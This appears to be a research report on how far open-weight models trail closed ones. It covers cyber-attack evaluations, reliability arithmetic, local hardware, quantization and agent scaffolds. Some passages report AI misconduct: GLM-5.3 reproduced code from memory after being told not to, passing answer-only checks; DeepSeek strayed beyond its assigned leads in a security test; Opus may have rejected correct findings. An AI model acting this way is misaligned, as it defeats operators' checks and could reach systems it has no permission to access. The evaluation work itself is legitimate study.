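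Two results from Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, suggest that endurance was at least part of the problem. Both were reported by Z.ai itself and appear in CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*. Z.ai said it kept GLM-5.2's base model and trained it further in longer and more varied task environments, and GLM-5.3 then did much better on security tasks. In a timed test, GLM-5.3 completed 105 tasks in two hours and 130 in six, while Anthropic's Mythos 5 completed 181 and 247. Tripling the time increased the number of completed tasks by 24% for GLM-5.3 and 36% for Mythos 5. Both results are inconclusive, because the extra training may also have taught new skills, and the tasks left after two hours were probably the harder ones.

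In AISI's tests, one attempt at the network cost $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, enough to pay for about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though V4 Pro's attempts usually ended early. The comparison is fairer on short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. On those, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for V4 Pro. The open-weight models were therefore much cheaper on tasks they could solve.

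AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence than the short-task results because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also made no special effort to maximize the open-weight models' performance, so its figures probably slightly understate what they can do.

### One completion in ten

AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, before Moonshot had published the weights. The way the model was hosted limited the tests they could run. Moonshot later released the weights under its own licence (TechInformed, *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*), so operators can now run K3 themselves.

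According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step network on average. GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the most capable American models averaged step 28.5. K3 completed the whole network once in ten attempts, while the best closed models did so six and seven times.

On ExploitBench, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. CAISI had scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% two weeks earlier, so a gap of two or three points between assessments probably means little. The benchmark awards partial credit, and K3's entire score came from it. K3 did not achieve the most serious result, full control over what the target runs, in any of the 41 tasks. The most capable closed models achieved it in 20 of the 41 on average.

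The simulated network is also easier than a real one. Nobody defends it, setting off alarms carries no penalty, and its designers made sure a path through it exists. UK AISI and CAISI conclude only that K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems when someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

### Reliability over many steps

K3 got through the network once, but an operator also needs to know how often it will succeed. Peak ability is a model's best result in any attempt, and reliability is how regularly it achieves that result. This difference matters much more on long tasks.

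If an agent completes each step of a task with probability *p*, and a single failure ruins the task, it completes a task of *n* steps with probability *pⁿ*. An agent that succeeds at 98% of steps therefore completes a 32-step task about 52% of the time (0.98³²). One that succeeds at 95% of steps completes it only about 19% of the time, although the two agents would score almost the same on a test of single steps.

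| Success per step | Success on a 32-step task | Longest task with at least 50% success | Longest task with at least 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 19% | 13 steps | 4 steps |
| 98% | 52% | 34 steps | 11 steps |
| 99% | 72% | 68 steps | 22 steps |

Halving the error rate from 2% to 1% doubles the length of task that an agent can manage, which is one reason a small difference in accuracy on short questions can become a large difference in time horizon. The length also depends on the required success rate. In the table, an agent that can handle 34 steps half the time can handle only 11 if it must succeed 80% of the time.

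The per-step success rate can also be estimated from the completion rate. Completing all 32 steps in one of ten attempts corresponds to about 93% success per step, and completing them in six or seven of ten corresponds to between 98% and 99%. By this simple estimate, K3 was only five or six percentage points per step behind the best closed models.

But real tasks don't meet the simple model's assumptions that every step is equally hard and that success at one step has no bearing on success at the next. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that in AISI's earlier tests, Claude Mythos Preview completed the 32-step network in six of ten attempts, but a seven-step attack on an industrial control system in only three of ten. Those seven steps must have been much harder on average. K3's results also fit the model poorly. An agent with 93%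 success per step would get through about 12 steps on average before its first failure, whereas K3 got through 17. We would expect this if most steps were fairly easy for K3 and a few hard ones stopped most of its attempts, though ten attempts are too few to be sure.

Failures can also cluster in particular attempts. An agent could get every step right in 95% of its attempts and every step wrong in the other 5%. It would succeed at 95% of steps on average, like the agent in the table's first row, but it would complete the whole task 95% of the time instead of 19%.

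An agent's chance of finishing a task also depends on how often it recovers from errors. An agent that runs its code, gets an error message and tries again hasn't failed the step yet. If an agent gets 95% of steps right the first time and corrects 60% of its mistakes, its success rate per step rises to 98% (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.6), and its chance of finishing 32 steps rises from 19% to 52%. If it corrects 80% of its mistakes, that chance is 72%. An agent can therefore gain as much by correcting its errors as by making fewer of them. But an error it doesn't detect can spoil later steps that it would otherwise have completed.

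Operators can sometimes make up for poor reliability by rerunning the whole task. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, ten attempts have a 65% chance of at least one success. The operator needs a verifier, a test or program that decides whether an attempt succeeded, and the failed attempts must do no damage. A programmer can throw away nine bad translations of a program and keep the tenth, but a shop whose agent has sent customers the wrong refunds can't fix them by running the agent again.

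### What repeated runs show

Ten attempts leave a lot of uncertainty. One success in ten is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%, and six in ten with a rate from 26% to 88%. If two models were equally likely to complete the network, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as one against six about 6% of the time. K3's average of 17 steps against 28.5 is stronger evidence of a real gap because it includes every attempt, not only the successful ones.

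A single run can be misleading. The security company Semgrep reports in *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost* that GLM-5.3 scored 23.8% at finding one kind of software flaw, lower than the 26.8% its predecessor GLM-5.2 scored. Semgrep warned that results vary from run to run and started repeating the test.

Anthropic published a larger set of repeated attempts in September 2026. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) on ExploitBench, and Claude Mythos Preview in 56 of 410 (14%). These rates are too close to rank the two models, which suggests that an open-weight model from August had about caught up with a closed model from April on this benchmark. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has argued for restricting access to such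 models, so it has an interest in presenting GLM-5.3 as dangerous, but no obvious commercial interest in reporting that a rival's model performs as well as its own.

GLM-5.3 did less well on longer tasks. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that it completed three of 13 multi-stage simulated attacks at least once in tests by the security research company Irregular. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, although the two sets of tests were not identical. "At least once" measures peak ability, so GLM-5.3's success rate on a single attempt may be lower still. In separate tests, Irregular found that the model reached correct answers by reproducing code from memory after being told not to. A test that checks only the final answer would count these as successes.

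### Four months or six to seven?

In October 2026, Epoch AI compared open-weight and closed models on a cybersecurity-only version of its index. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model, at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. CAISI had put the same model only about four months behind.

Much of the disagreement about the lag seems to come from the choice of end date. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give GLM-5.3 a score of 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The lag is six to seven months if counted from March or April to Epoch's publication in October, but about four if counted from April to GLM-5.3's release in August. The shorter figure is how far behind the model was when it came out, and the longer one is how far behind an operator choosing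 a model in October would be, since nothing better was available to download.

By then, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had both reached 171. Mantell and Stewart caution that some scores are based on only a few tests.

An earlier study that used time horizons reached a similar estimate. Lyptus Research, an AI safety company, tested models on 291 offensive security tasks and found open-weight models about 5.7 months behind closed ones, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus also found that the time horizon on these tasks has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so the best open-weight models could handle tasks about half as long as the best closed models could. The results depend on the token budget, though. When Lyptus raised the limit from two million tokens to ten million, GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon grew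 from 3.1 hours to 10.5.

### A test in which open models came out ahead

A Security, an Israeli company that sells automated security testing, published a test on 23 November 2026 in which two open-weight models matched or beat every closed model tested. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the company compared DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 with five models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. The company built new web applications so that no model could have seen them in training, and gave each one 14 planted flaws and some realistic defences. Every model worked inside A Security's four-agent system, followed the same 100 leads and had three runs.

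DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run, the highest figure in the test. GLM-5.3 found 86% per run but was the only model to find every flaw at least once over three runs. DeepSeek is therefore the better choice for a single run, and GLM-5.3 is better if an operator can combine the results of three. The best closed model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, also found 86% per run but no more than 93% in total.

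This test was narrower than the 32-step network, so its result does not necessarily contradict a lag of several months. A Security's system supplied the leads and divided the work, so each model had to investigate a specific suspicion rather than plan a long operation alone. The test also included no Anthropic models. The results suggest that a scaffold that breaks work into short pieces can hide much of a model's weakness on long tasks.

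Another company's test with a fixed scaffold gave a more mixed ranking. In *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini tested eight models in the system their company, Hacktron, uses for security reviews, and scored how well each found 15 flaws in a real application. GPT-5.5 scored 89%, DeepSeek V4 69%, GLM-5.2 60% and Claude Opus 4.8 46%. The company guesses that Opus's safeguards may have interfered, or that its reasoning led it to reject correct findings. If safeguards were the cause, the score is a poor measure of Opus's underlying ability, but it is still useful to customers who can get only the version with safeguards.

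DeepSeek was also cheap in A Security's test, at $0.81 per confirmed flaw, against $9.54 to $31.85 for the closed models. GLM-5.3 cost $10.49, slightly more than the cheapest closed model. These figures cover only part of the system, and A Security calculated GLM-5.3's cost from list prices but used actual spending for the other models. The figures also don't show what a local agent would cost, because the models ran through outside providers.

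DeepSeek's weakness was reporting findings outside its assigned lead, which it did on at least 4.5% of leads, compared with less than 2.5% for every other model. A Security points out that this hardly matters to an attacker, but a company that hires a tester usually gives permission to examine only certain systems, and an agent that strays could access others without permission. DeepSeek had the best score in the test, which counted the flaws found and not this kind of error, but it also needed the closest supervision.

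### Agent work outside cybersecurity

AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its results, and controlled tests of open-weight agents on ordinary work are much scarcer. They include FrontierSWE, which covers difficult software projects, and CAISI's PortBench. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that in August GLM-5.3, running in Anthropic's Claude Code scaffold, ranked second on FrontierSWE behind Claude Fable 5, and that GLM-5.2 ranked fifth. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 had not yet been released.

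Models did worse when Epoch AI tried to automate its own work. It gave six models 11 tasks that its staff do, such as designing graphics, building interactive data tools and drafting short research reports. Each model had its own workspace, about as much background information as a new employee would get, and one attempt per task with no human help. Mantell and Stewart report that no model reliably met Epoch's standards. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra roughly tied for first. The closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, but the open-weight models struggled even with those.

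Eleven tasks with one attempt each can't give a precise measure of the gap, and Epoch judged the work by its own standards. But the tests resemble how many people want to use a local agent, giving it an unfamiliar job and getting a usable result the first time. GLM-5.3's high rank on FrontierSWE may have more to do with the kind of work Z.ai trained it for, since the company's co-founder Tang Jie described the model as "built to code".

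## What runs on hardware that individuals and small organisations own

People usually can't run the best open-weight model on their own hardware, mainly because it needs too much memory. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3, the lag of open-weight models on Epoch's index nearly halved. But K3 needs about four times as much memory as GLM-5.2, so the lag didn't change for an operator whose server was just big enough for GLM-5.2.

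### Memory for the weights

The memory a model's weights need, in bytes, is the number of parameters (individual weights) times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. Quantization lowers the bits per parameter.

| Model | Parameters | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A typical model for home use | 32 billion | 64 GB | 32 GB | 16 GB |
| gpt-oss-120b | about 120 billion | 240 GB | 120 GB | 60 GB |
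| GLM-5.2 | 744 billion | 1.5 TB | 744 GB | 372 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5.6 TB | 2.8 TB | 1.4 TB |

Moonshot publishes K3 in a 4-bit format, but the download is about 1.56 TB according to Tom's Hardware, or nearly 4.5 bits per parameter. Files in 4-bit formats are normally somewhat larger than 4 bits per parameter because they also store scaling factors for small groups of weights, and developers often keep sensitive parts of a model at higher precision.

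To run at a good speed, a model needs its weights to fit in the memory of a graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most language models. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card, has 32 GB of memory. The software that runs the model can put the overflow in the computer's ordinary memory, but this makes the model much slower.

### Memory for a long session

An agent also needs memory for its session. The runner stores intermediate results for every token so far in a key-value cache, so that it does not have to process the whole conversation again for each new token. The cache grows with the length of the conversation.

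Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 how large a model fits on a graphics card, assuming 4-bit weights, an 8-bit cache and a design like that of Meta's Llama models. A conversation of 8,000 tokens needs a cache of about 7 GB, and the software that runs the model takes another 2 GB. That leaves room for a model of about 27 billion parameters on a 24 GB card and about 40 billion on a 32 GB card.

Agents easily exceed 8,000 tokens, since the scaffold keeps adding files and test results to the history. At 20,000 tokens, the cache in Epoch's estimate grows to about 16 GB. By the same arithmetic, the largest model that fits falls to about 25 billion parameters on the 32 GB card and 11 billion on the 24 GB card. Some newer models need a much smaller cache, so these limits are too low for them. But an operator with a small card still has to choose between a larger model and a longer history. With the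 larger model, the scaffold must shorten the history more often, and the agent may lose details that it needs later.

### Sparse models are faster but not smaller

Many recent models are sparse, meaning they use only some of their parameters for each token. They contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and activate a few at a time. According to *Hosting 3T-Class MoEs (Kimi K3) on Recycled Hardware*, a user's post on Hugging Face, K3 has 896 experts and uses 16 per token. The next token may need a different 16, so all 896 must be available.

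Two models from Alibaba's Qwen family show the trade-off between memory and computation. Qwen3.6-27B is dense, so it uses all 27 billion parameters for every token. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is sparse and uses only 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters per token. At 4 bits per parameter, the sparse model needs about 19 GB for its weights, compared with about 15 GB for the dense one, but only a ninth of the computation per token.

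For a single user, the speed of reading weights from memory usually limits how fast a model generates tokens. CodeSOTA's *RTX 5090. Specs, benchmarks, $/hr* (2026) lists the card's peak rate as 1,792 GB per second. If the card must read 15 GB for each token, it can't produce more than about 120 tokens a second. The sparse model's limit would be about 1,100. Actual speeds are lower, because no card sustains its peak rate and running a model involves other work, but the sparse model's advantage is large for an agent that makes hundreds of model calls.

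### Who can afford what

Hardware prices rise steeply with model size. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) compares about $2,000 for a gaming card with more than $25,000 for an H100, one of Nvidia's data-centre chips. For hardware in between, Kapook (2026) reports one social-media user's round figures of $4,000 to $5,000 for small computers with 128 GB of memory and $10,000 for an RTX 6000 Pro, a workstation card. That user's figures show only the order of magnitude.

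| Hardware | Rough price | A model that fits at about 4 bits | Likely owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming card with 32 GB | $2,000 | Qwen3.6-27B | An individual |
| Desktop or laptop with 128 GB | $4,000 to $5,000 | gpt-oss-120b | An enthusiast or a small office |
| Server with eight workstation cards | $80,000 for the cards | GLM-5.2 | A company or university department |
| Cluster of 64 data-centre chips | $1.6 million or more for the chips | Kimi K3 | A large company or cloud provider |

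The GLM-5.2 setup comes from *The Desktop Frontier*, a talk by Osman (2026), who founded a company that promotes local AI. Yotta Labs (2026), which also has a commercial interest in the subject, lists eight Nvidia H200 data-centre chips for the model at 8 bits, or four at 4 bits.

The cluster in the last row follows Mozilla's recommended configuration for K3, priced at $25,000 per chip. Tom's Hardware reports that vLLM's developers ask for at least eight of Nvidia's much larger GB300 chips, and several machines for heavy traffic. A hobbyist could try to run K3 from the ordinary memory of old servers, as the Hugging Face post proposes, but the long wait for every reply would limit its usefulness as an agent.

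The 128 GB computers have plenty of memory but often read it slowly. The user cited by Kapook puts the usable rate of one AMD chip at about 180 GB per second, a tenth of the RTX 5090's peak. At that rate, a dense 27-billion-parameter model could produce at most 12 tokens a second. These machines are better suited to sparse models, which need a lot of memory but read little of it for each token.

Someone who can't justify spending $80,000 on cards can still use the server tier by renting a suitable machine for an afternoon. CAISI used cloud servers to test GLM-5.2. Renting makes less sense for an agent that has to run continuously.

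### How far behind each tier is

The lag of four to seven months described in the previous section applies almost unchanged to a small organisation with its own server, because GLM-5.2 fits on such a machine.

Mozilla's report on open-source AI also sorts open models by the hardware they need. According to Tom's Hardware, the best open model that fits on one server scored 52.6, 10 points below the top score, and the best that fits on one GPU scored 40, 23 points below. K3, the best open model of any size, was only two or three points behind the leading closed models at the time. So most of the gap for a home user with a single GPU came from the hardware, and little of it came from using an open model.

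Tom's Hardware doesn't specify which GPU the chart assumes. One gaming card has 32 GB of memory, but a single data-centre B300 can run Inkling-Small, an open model that needs at least 180 GB. If the chart includes chips like the B300, the gap for a gaming card could be larger than 23 points.

In August 2025, Epoch AI published the best-known estimate of how many months local models lag behind the leading ones. It found that the best open models that fit on a gaming graphics card matched the leading models of 6 to 12 months earlier, though the average lag varied with the measure. For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond in July 2025, about the same as OpenAI's o1 from December 2024.

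| Measure | Average lag of models that fit on a gaming card |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis' index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning questions) | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena (users' votes between two replies) | 12.4 months |

In *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025), Epoch AI drew the policy conclusion that frontier AI capabilities would probably be widely available without restrictions in less than a year.

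The estimated lag may be too short for agents. Three of the four measures are based on answers to questions or users' preferences, and the fourth, the composite index, included both of the question tests in the table. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 showed that a model can keep up on such questions and still fall well behind on long tasks. Epoch warned that developers are more likely to optimise small models for particular benchmarks, which would make the practical lag longer. The estimate also assumed short conversations.

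Epoch AI has not repeated the estimate. Its list of work on the subject, *Open-weight models*, included nothing newer on consumer hardware in late November 2026. The estimate is therefore best read as describing the time when it was made.

Osman predicted in mid-2026 that a single RTX 5090 would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 in about 18 months (late 2027), and called this estimate conservative. He means a future, smaller model, since GLM-5.2's weights need more than ten times the card's memory.

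His argument relies on a study of 51 open models, which found that the number of parameters needed for a given performance halves about every three and a half months. Going from 744 billion parameters to the 40 billion that fit on the card takes a little over four halvings, or about 15 months, so the forecast follows from the trend. But the study used models that had not been further trained for chat or tool use, and tested them on five standard benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and writing short programs. Nobody has shown that the number of parameters needed to finish long tasks falls at the same rate.

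Even if Osman is right, a gaming card would reach GLM-5.2's level about two years after a closed model did, since Gemini 3 Pro passed that level on Epoch's index in November 2025. That lag is at least twice Epoch's estimate. The true lag could easily lie between the two, because Epoch's estimate is out of date and the two-year figure relies on one person's prediction.

### What quantization does to an agent

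Comparisons of this kind usually use scores from models run at or near full precision, but home users almost always run 4-bit versions. Standard benchmarks suggest that 4-bit versions score only a point or two lower. Three studies from 2026 tested whether the loss is also this small for agents.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding models on 115 competition problems, three times each. The models could run their programs and revise them. None lost a statistically significant amount of accuracy when quantized to 4 bits. The largest drop was in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which solved 13.9% of the problems at 16 bits and 10.7% or 11.0% at 4 bits, depending on the quantization method. That drop was nearly a quarter of its successes and close to statistically significant, so a larger test might well have confirmed a loss.

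The study still supports using 4 bits when memory is short. The 14-billion-parameter model at 4 bits solved between 9% and 10% of the problems, slightly more than the 7-billion-parameter model at 16 bits (7.8%), and needed little more than half the memory.

Quantization also changed how the models solved problems. At 16 bits, the smallest one solved 17 problems without running any code and 10 by testing and revising. With one 4-bit method, it solved none without running code and 25 by testing and revising. Mistral's Devstral changed in the opposite direction and almost stopped using its tool correctly.

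#### More errors behind the same score

An agent can also become less reliable while its score stays the same. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from the Gemma and Qwen families at 16, 8 and 4 bits. At each precision, each model handled 456 simulated customer-service conversations for a shop or a phone company.

Google's Gemma-4-31B completed 66.7% of the phone company's tasks at 16 bits and 65.4% at 4 bits, not a meaningful difference. But at 4 bits, 38.3% of its tool calls named a tool it didn't have, up from 19.5% at 16 bits. Nearly all of these calls named real tools that only the customer could use, such as the airplane mode switch on their phone.

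The score hardly changed because the benchmark allows ten failed calls per conversation, and the agent usually had time to recover. Jang and colleagues recalculated the results as if only two failures were allowed. The 16-bit agent's success rate fell by 10 points and the 4-bit agent's by 25, which widened the gap between them from 1.3 points to 16.7. This is a projection from existing conversations, so agents run under the stricter limit might do somewhat better or worse. Still, the projection suggests that 4-bit weights are riskier where a wrong action is hard to undo, as with the refunds in the earlier example.

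Most of the models were not affected this way. Qwen3.6-27B called the wrong tool in about 0.4% of cases at 16 bits and 0.5% at 4 bits. Wrong-tool calls rose significantly in only two of ten combinations of model and setting, and 8-bit weights caused no significant damage anywhere.

Jang and colleagues attribute the pattern to near-ties between possible next tokens. Rounding the weights slightly shifts the model's preferences, which changes its choice only when two options are almost equal. A quantized model should therefore make the same kinds of mistakes more often, with few new kinds. This fits Gemma-4-31B well, since only 3 of its 1,646 wrong-tool calls at 4 bits named a tool that it had never wrongly called at 16 bits. However, a sparse Gemma model with almost the same error rate at 16 bits got only slightly worse when quantized. A high error rate before quantization is therefore a warning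 sign, but an operator can't use it to predict how much worse the agent will become.

An operator can find such errors in the agent's logs and sometimes fix them easily. When the scaffold responded to each failed call by prompting Gemma to diagnose the error and listing its available tools again, wrong-tool calls at 4 bits fell to 2.9% and the success rate rose to 71.3%.

#### Long sessions and failed tools

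Jang and colleagues found no sign that the damage from quantization grows over a session, a pattern that would be especially bad for agents. Gemma's error rate at 4 bits was between 1.3 and 2 times the 16-bit rate at every stage of the conversation, and at both precisions it was lower in the longest contexts. But a typical conversation had about 16 agent turns, far fewer than the hundreds of tool calls in a long coding task. The researchers also kept the key-value cache at 16 bits, so the results don't show the effect of compressing it, which someone might want to do to fit a long session onto a small card.

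*Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs* (Hu, 2026) tests whether agents recover when a tool briefly stops working. Hu ran two older small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, in llama.cpp at 8 and 4 bits on 20 order-processing tasks, using five versions of the instructions.

Neither precision was consistently better. With one set of instructions, the 8-bit Qwen model's overall success rate was 33 points higher than the 4-bit model's, and with another it was 28 points lower. The 8-bit Llama model led with all five sets of instructions, by as much as 28 points, but partly because the scaffold accepted calculations such as "200.0 * 0.5", which the model often submitted when the instructions asked for a number. When Hu rescored the same runs and rejected such answers, the 28-point lead became a 15-point deficit. To find out whether 4 bits is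 good enough with models this small, an operator has to test the exact model, instructions and scaffold that the agent will use.

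## Experiments with scaffolding and extra computation at run time

An operator who can't run a better model can still improve the scaffold around the one they have, or let it work longer and try more than once. Either change can greatly raise an agent's success rate. It is less clear whether either makes up for a weaker model, because closed models can use the same scaffolds and extra attempts.

### What a scaffold can change

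One option is to replace the ordinary agent loop, in which the model chooses every step, with a fixed workflow. A programmer sets the workflow's stages in advance, such as finding the faulty file, writing a repair and testing it. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, collects published results for software repair. GPT-4o, an older closed model, solved 38.8% of the problems in a fixed workflow called Agentless, but only 23.2% in SWE-agent, which let it choose its own steps.

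Newer models seem to need less guidance. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 76.8% of the problems with mini-SWE-agent, which is about 100 lines of Python, and 77.6% with the far more elaborate OpenHands.

A scaffold can also give the model better tools, such as separate functions for searching and editing files, or manage its context by deciding what to keep as the conversation grows. It can prevent the model from stopping until the required files exist. It can also divide the work among several agents, for example with one agent that plans and others that carry out the plan.

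Dividing the work among several agents doesn't always help. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared scaffolds on a benchmark for general assistants. On the harder questions, a multi-agent scaffold beat a single loop with Anthropic's models but not with other developers' models.

### Completion checks for small local models

Models small enough to run at home often stop before they have finished a task. Wang and Huang (2026) built a scaffold, Mingbird, to prevent this. It checks the working folder before accepting a model's signal that the task is done, and it runs on a consumer graphics card through Ollama.

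Wang and Huang compared Mingbird with three other open-source scaffolds on 18 tasks, such as cleaning data, fixing a bug and planning a software release. A program scored the files that each agent left behind, from 0 to 1.

| Size of the open-weight model | Mingbird | Best of the other three scaffolds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 0.821 | 0.271 |
| 4 billion | 0.876 | 0.801 |
| 12 billion | 0.906 | 0.772 |
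| 35 billion | 0.941 | 0.896 |

The smallest model scored higher in Mingbird than the 12-billion-parameter model did in any other scaffold. In the other scaffolds, the smallest model stopped within two minutes in 53 of 54 runs, although it had at least 90 minutes for each task, so more time would not have helped.

Wang and Huang tested how much the checks contributed by switching off five of the six on 18 new tasks and changing nothing else. The smallest model's average score fell from 0.861 to 0.710. Simply telling the model to verify its work before finishing did not close the gap between Mingbird and the other scaffolds, so the scaffold has to run the checks itself.

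Mingbird's advantage may be smaller on other work, because Wang and Huang wrote the tasks and the rival scaffolds were mostly designed for large cloud models. With the smallest model, a later version of Mingbird also scored 0.126 lower than the original on a subset of nine tasks. The experiment with the checks is better evidence because it kept the model and scaffold the same.

### Larger open models

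In a test of software repair, the choice of scaffold made much less difference to the best open-weight models. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) ran three open-weight models on 642 tasks in three scaffolds. Mini-swe-agent offers only a command line, while Pi and OpenCode add tools for reading, searching and editing files. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
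|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 |

Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 solved nearly every task, so they had little room to improve. But GLM-5.3's results also varied little on the 51 hardest tasks, where it solved 43 or 44 with every scaffold. Inkling, a weaker model, solved between 21 and 32 of them, depending on the scaffold.

The scaffold had a larger effect on K3's token use, which was 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent. *BankerToolBench* (2026) similarly found that, for closed models doing investment-banking work, the scaffold had a modest effect on quality and a substantial one on running time.

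Starace's test contradicted his prediction that scaffolds would matter less as models improve. The scaffold changed one model's accuracy by as much as 28 percentage points, and on the harder questions the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from a structured scaffold. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), which uses "harness" to mean scaffold, cites an even larger effect on software tasks, where GPT-5 scored 46% in SWE-agent and 12% in a general-purpose scaffold.

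These results are compatible if an unsuitable scaffold can ruin almost any model's score, while several good scaffolds for the same job produce similar scores. In that case, replacing a bad scaffold with a good one could greatly improve the score, but switching to another good one probably wouldn't.

### Why repeated attempts need a verifier

An operator can also run the same agent several times. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*. With ten attempts, an agent that succeeds 20% of the time would have about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once.

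But the operator usually needs one result, and choosing among the ten attempts at random leaves the success rate at 20%. Reaching 89% requires a verifier that always recognises a correct attempt.

Real verifiers make mistakes. Suppose an agent gets 20 of 100 attempts right, and the verifier accepts 90% of correct attempts and 10% of wrong ones. The verifier then accepts 18 correct attempts and 8 wrong ones, so only 18 of the 26 accepted attempts (69%) are correct. Running the agent more often doesn't change that proportion.

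*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the general formula. Let *a* be the probability that an attempt is both correct and accepted, and *s* the probability that it is accepted, correct or not. An operator who makes *k* attempts and picks at random from the accepted ones succeeds with probability (*a*/*s*)(1 − (1 − *s*)*ᵏ*). The second factor is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one attempt, and *a*/*s* is the ceiling on the success rate. The table applies this formula to the same agent, with a verifier that accepts 90% of correct attempts.

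| Wrong attempts that the verifier accepts | Success with ten attempts | Ceiling with unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 84% | 96% |
| 10% | 66% | 69% |
| 30% | 43% | 43% |
| 90% | 20% | 20% |

The verifier in the last row can't tell right from wrong, so it is no better than choosing at random.

The formula for at least one success also assumes a single task with a known *p*. Applying it to an average over many tasks overstates the benefit of repetition. In Iyengar's example, the small open-weight model Llama-3-8B solves competition mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. The formula predicts at least one success in ten attempts on 96% of problems, but the measured figure is 61%. The model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems, however often it tries.

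#### Tasks that are hard to check

Programmers can often check a repair by running tests. Without tests, a common substitute is to take the answer the model gives most often. With the same Llama model, the accuracy of this majority vote stayed near 43%, even when at least one of the model's attempts was correct for 98% of the problems.

Another substitute is to ask other models to judge the answers, but extra judgements help only if the judges make different mistakes. On one set of mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight judges, and adding more judges did not help. On GPQA's science questions, using nine judgements instead of one raised the success rate by up to 4.8 points.

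The same problem applies to much office work. A scaffold can confirm that a report exists and has the right headings, as Mingbird's checks do, but it can't easily confirm that the conclusions are correct. Repeated attempts should therefore help a local coding agent more than one that writes research summaries.

### Repeated attempts at software repair

Several research groups have given open-weight software agents repeated attempts at the same task. In most of these experiments, the groups had also retrained the model, so only the gain from the extra attempts is relevant here.

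*SWE-World* (2026) shows how much the gain from repeated attempts depends on the verifier that chooses among them. A 32-billion-parameter agent solved 55.0% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified with one attempt. With eight attempts and a verifier that predicted test outcomes, it solved 68.2%. With two other verifiers choosing among eight attempts, it solved only 59.4% and 59.6%.

In *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026), having a verifier choose among 32 attempts raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score by 4.5 points and smaller models' scores by up to 7.9 points, but a substantial gap remained between the attempts the verifier chose and the best ones available. *R2E-Gym* (2025) narrowed this kind of gap by combining a verifier that ran tests with one that judged the repair without running it, which worked better than using either alone.

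A verifier can also worsen results when the agent makes only one attempt. Iyengar reanalysed attempts by R2E-Gym's agent and found that filtering single attempts through a model-based verifier lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%. The verifier rejected some correct repairs, and there was no other attempt to submit instead.

Starting every attempt from scratch is wasteful, so some scaffolds search by continuing from promising points in earlier attempts. *SWE-Replay* (2026) did this and cut costs by up to 17.4% compared with fresh attempts, while solving more problems. It worked with the open-weight model Devstral-Small-2 as well as with closed models.

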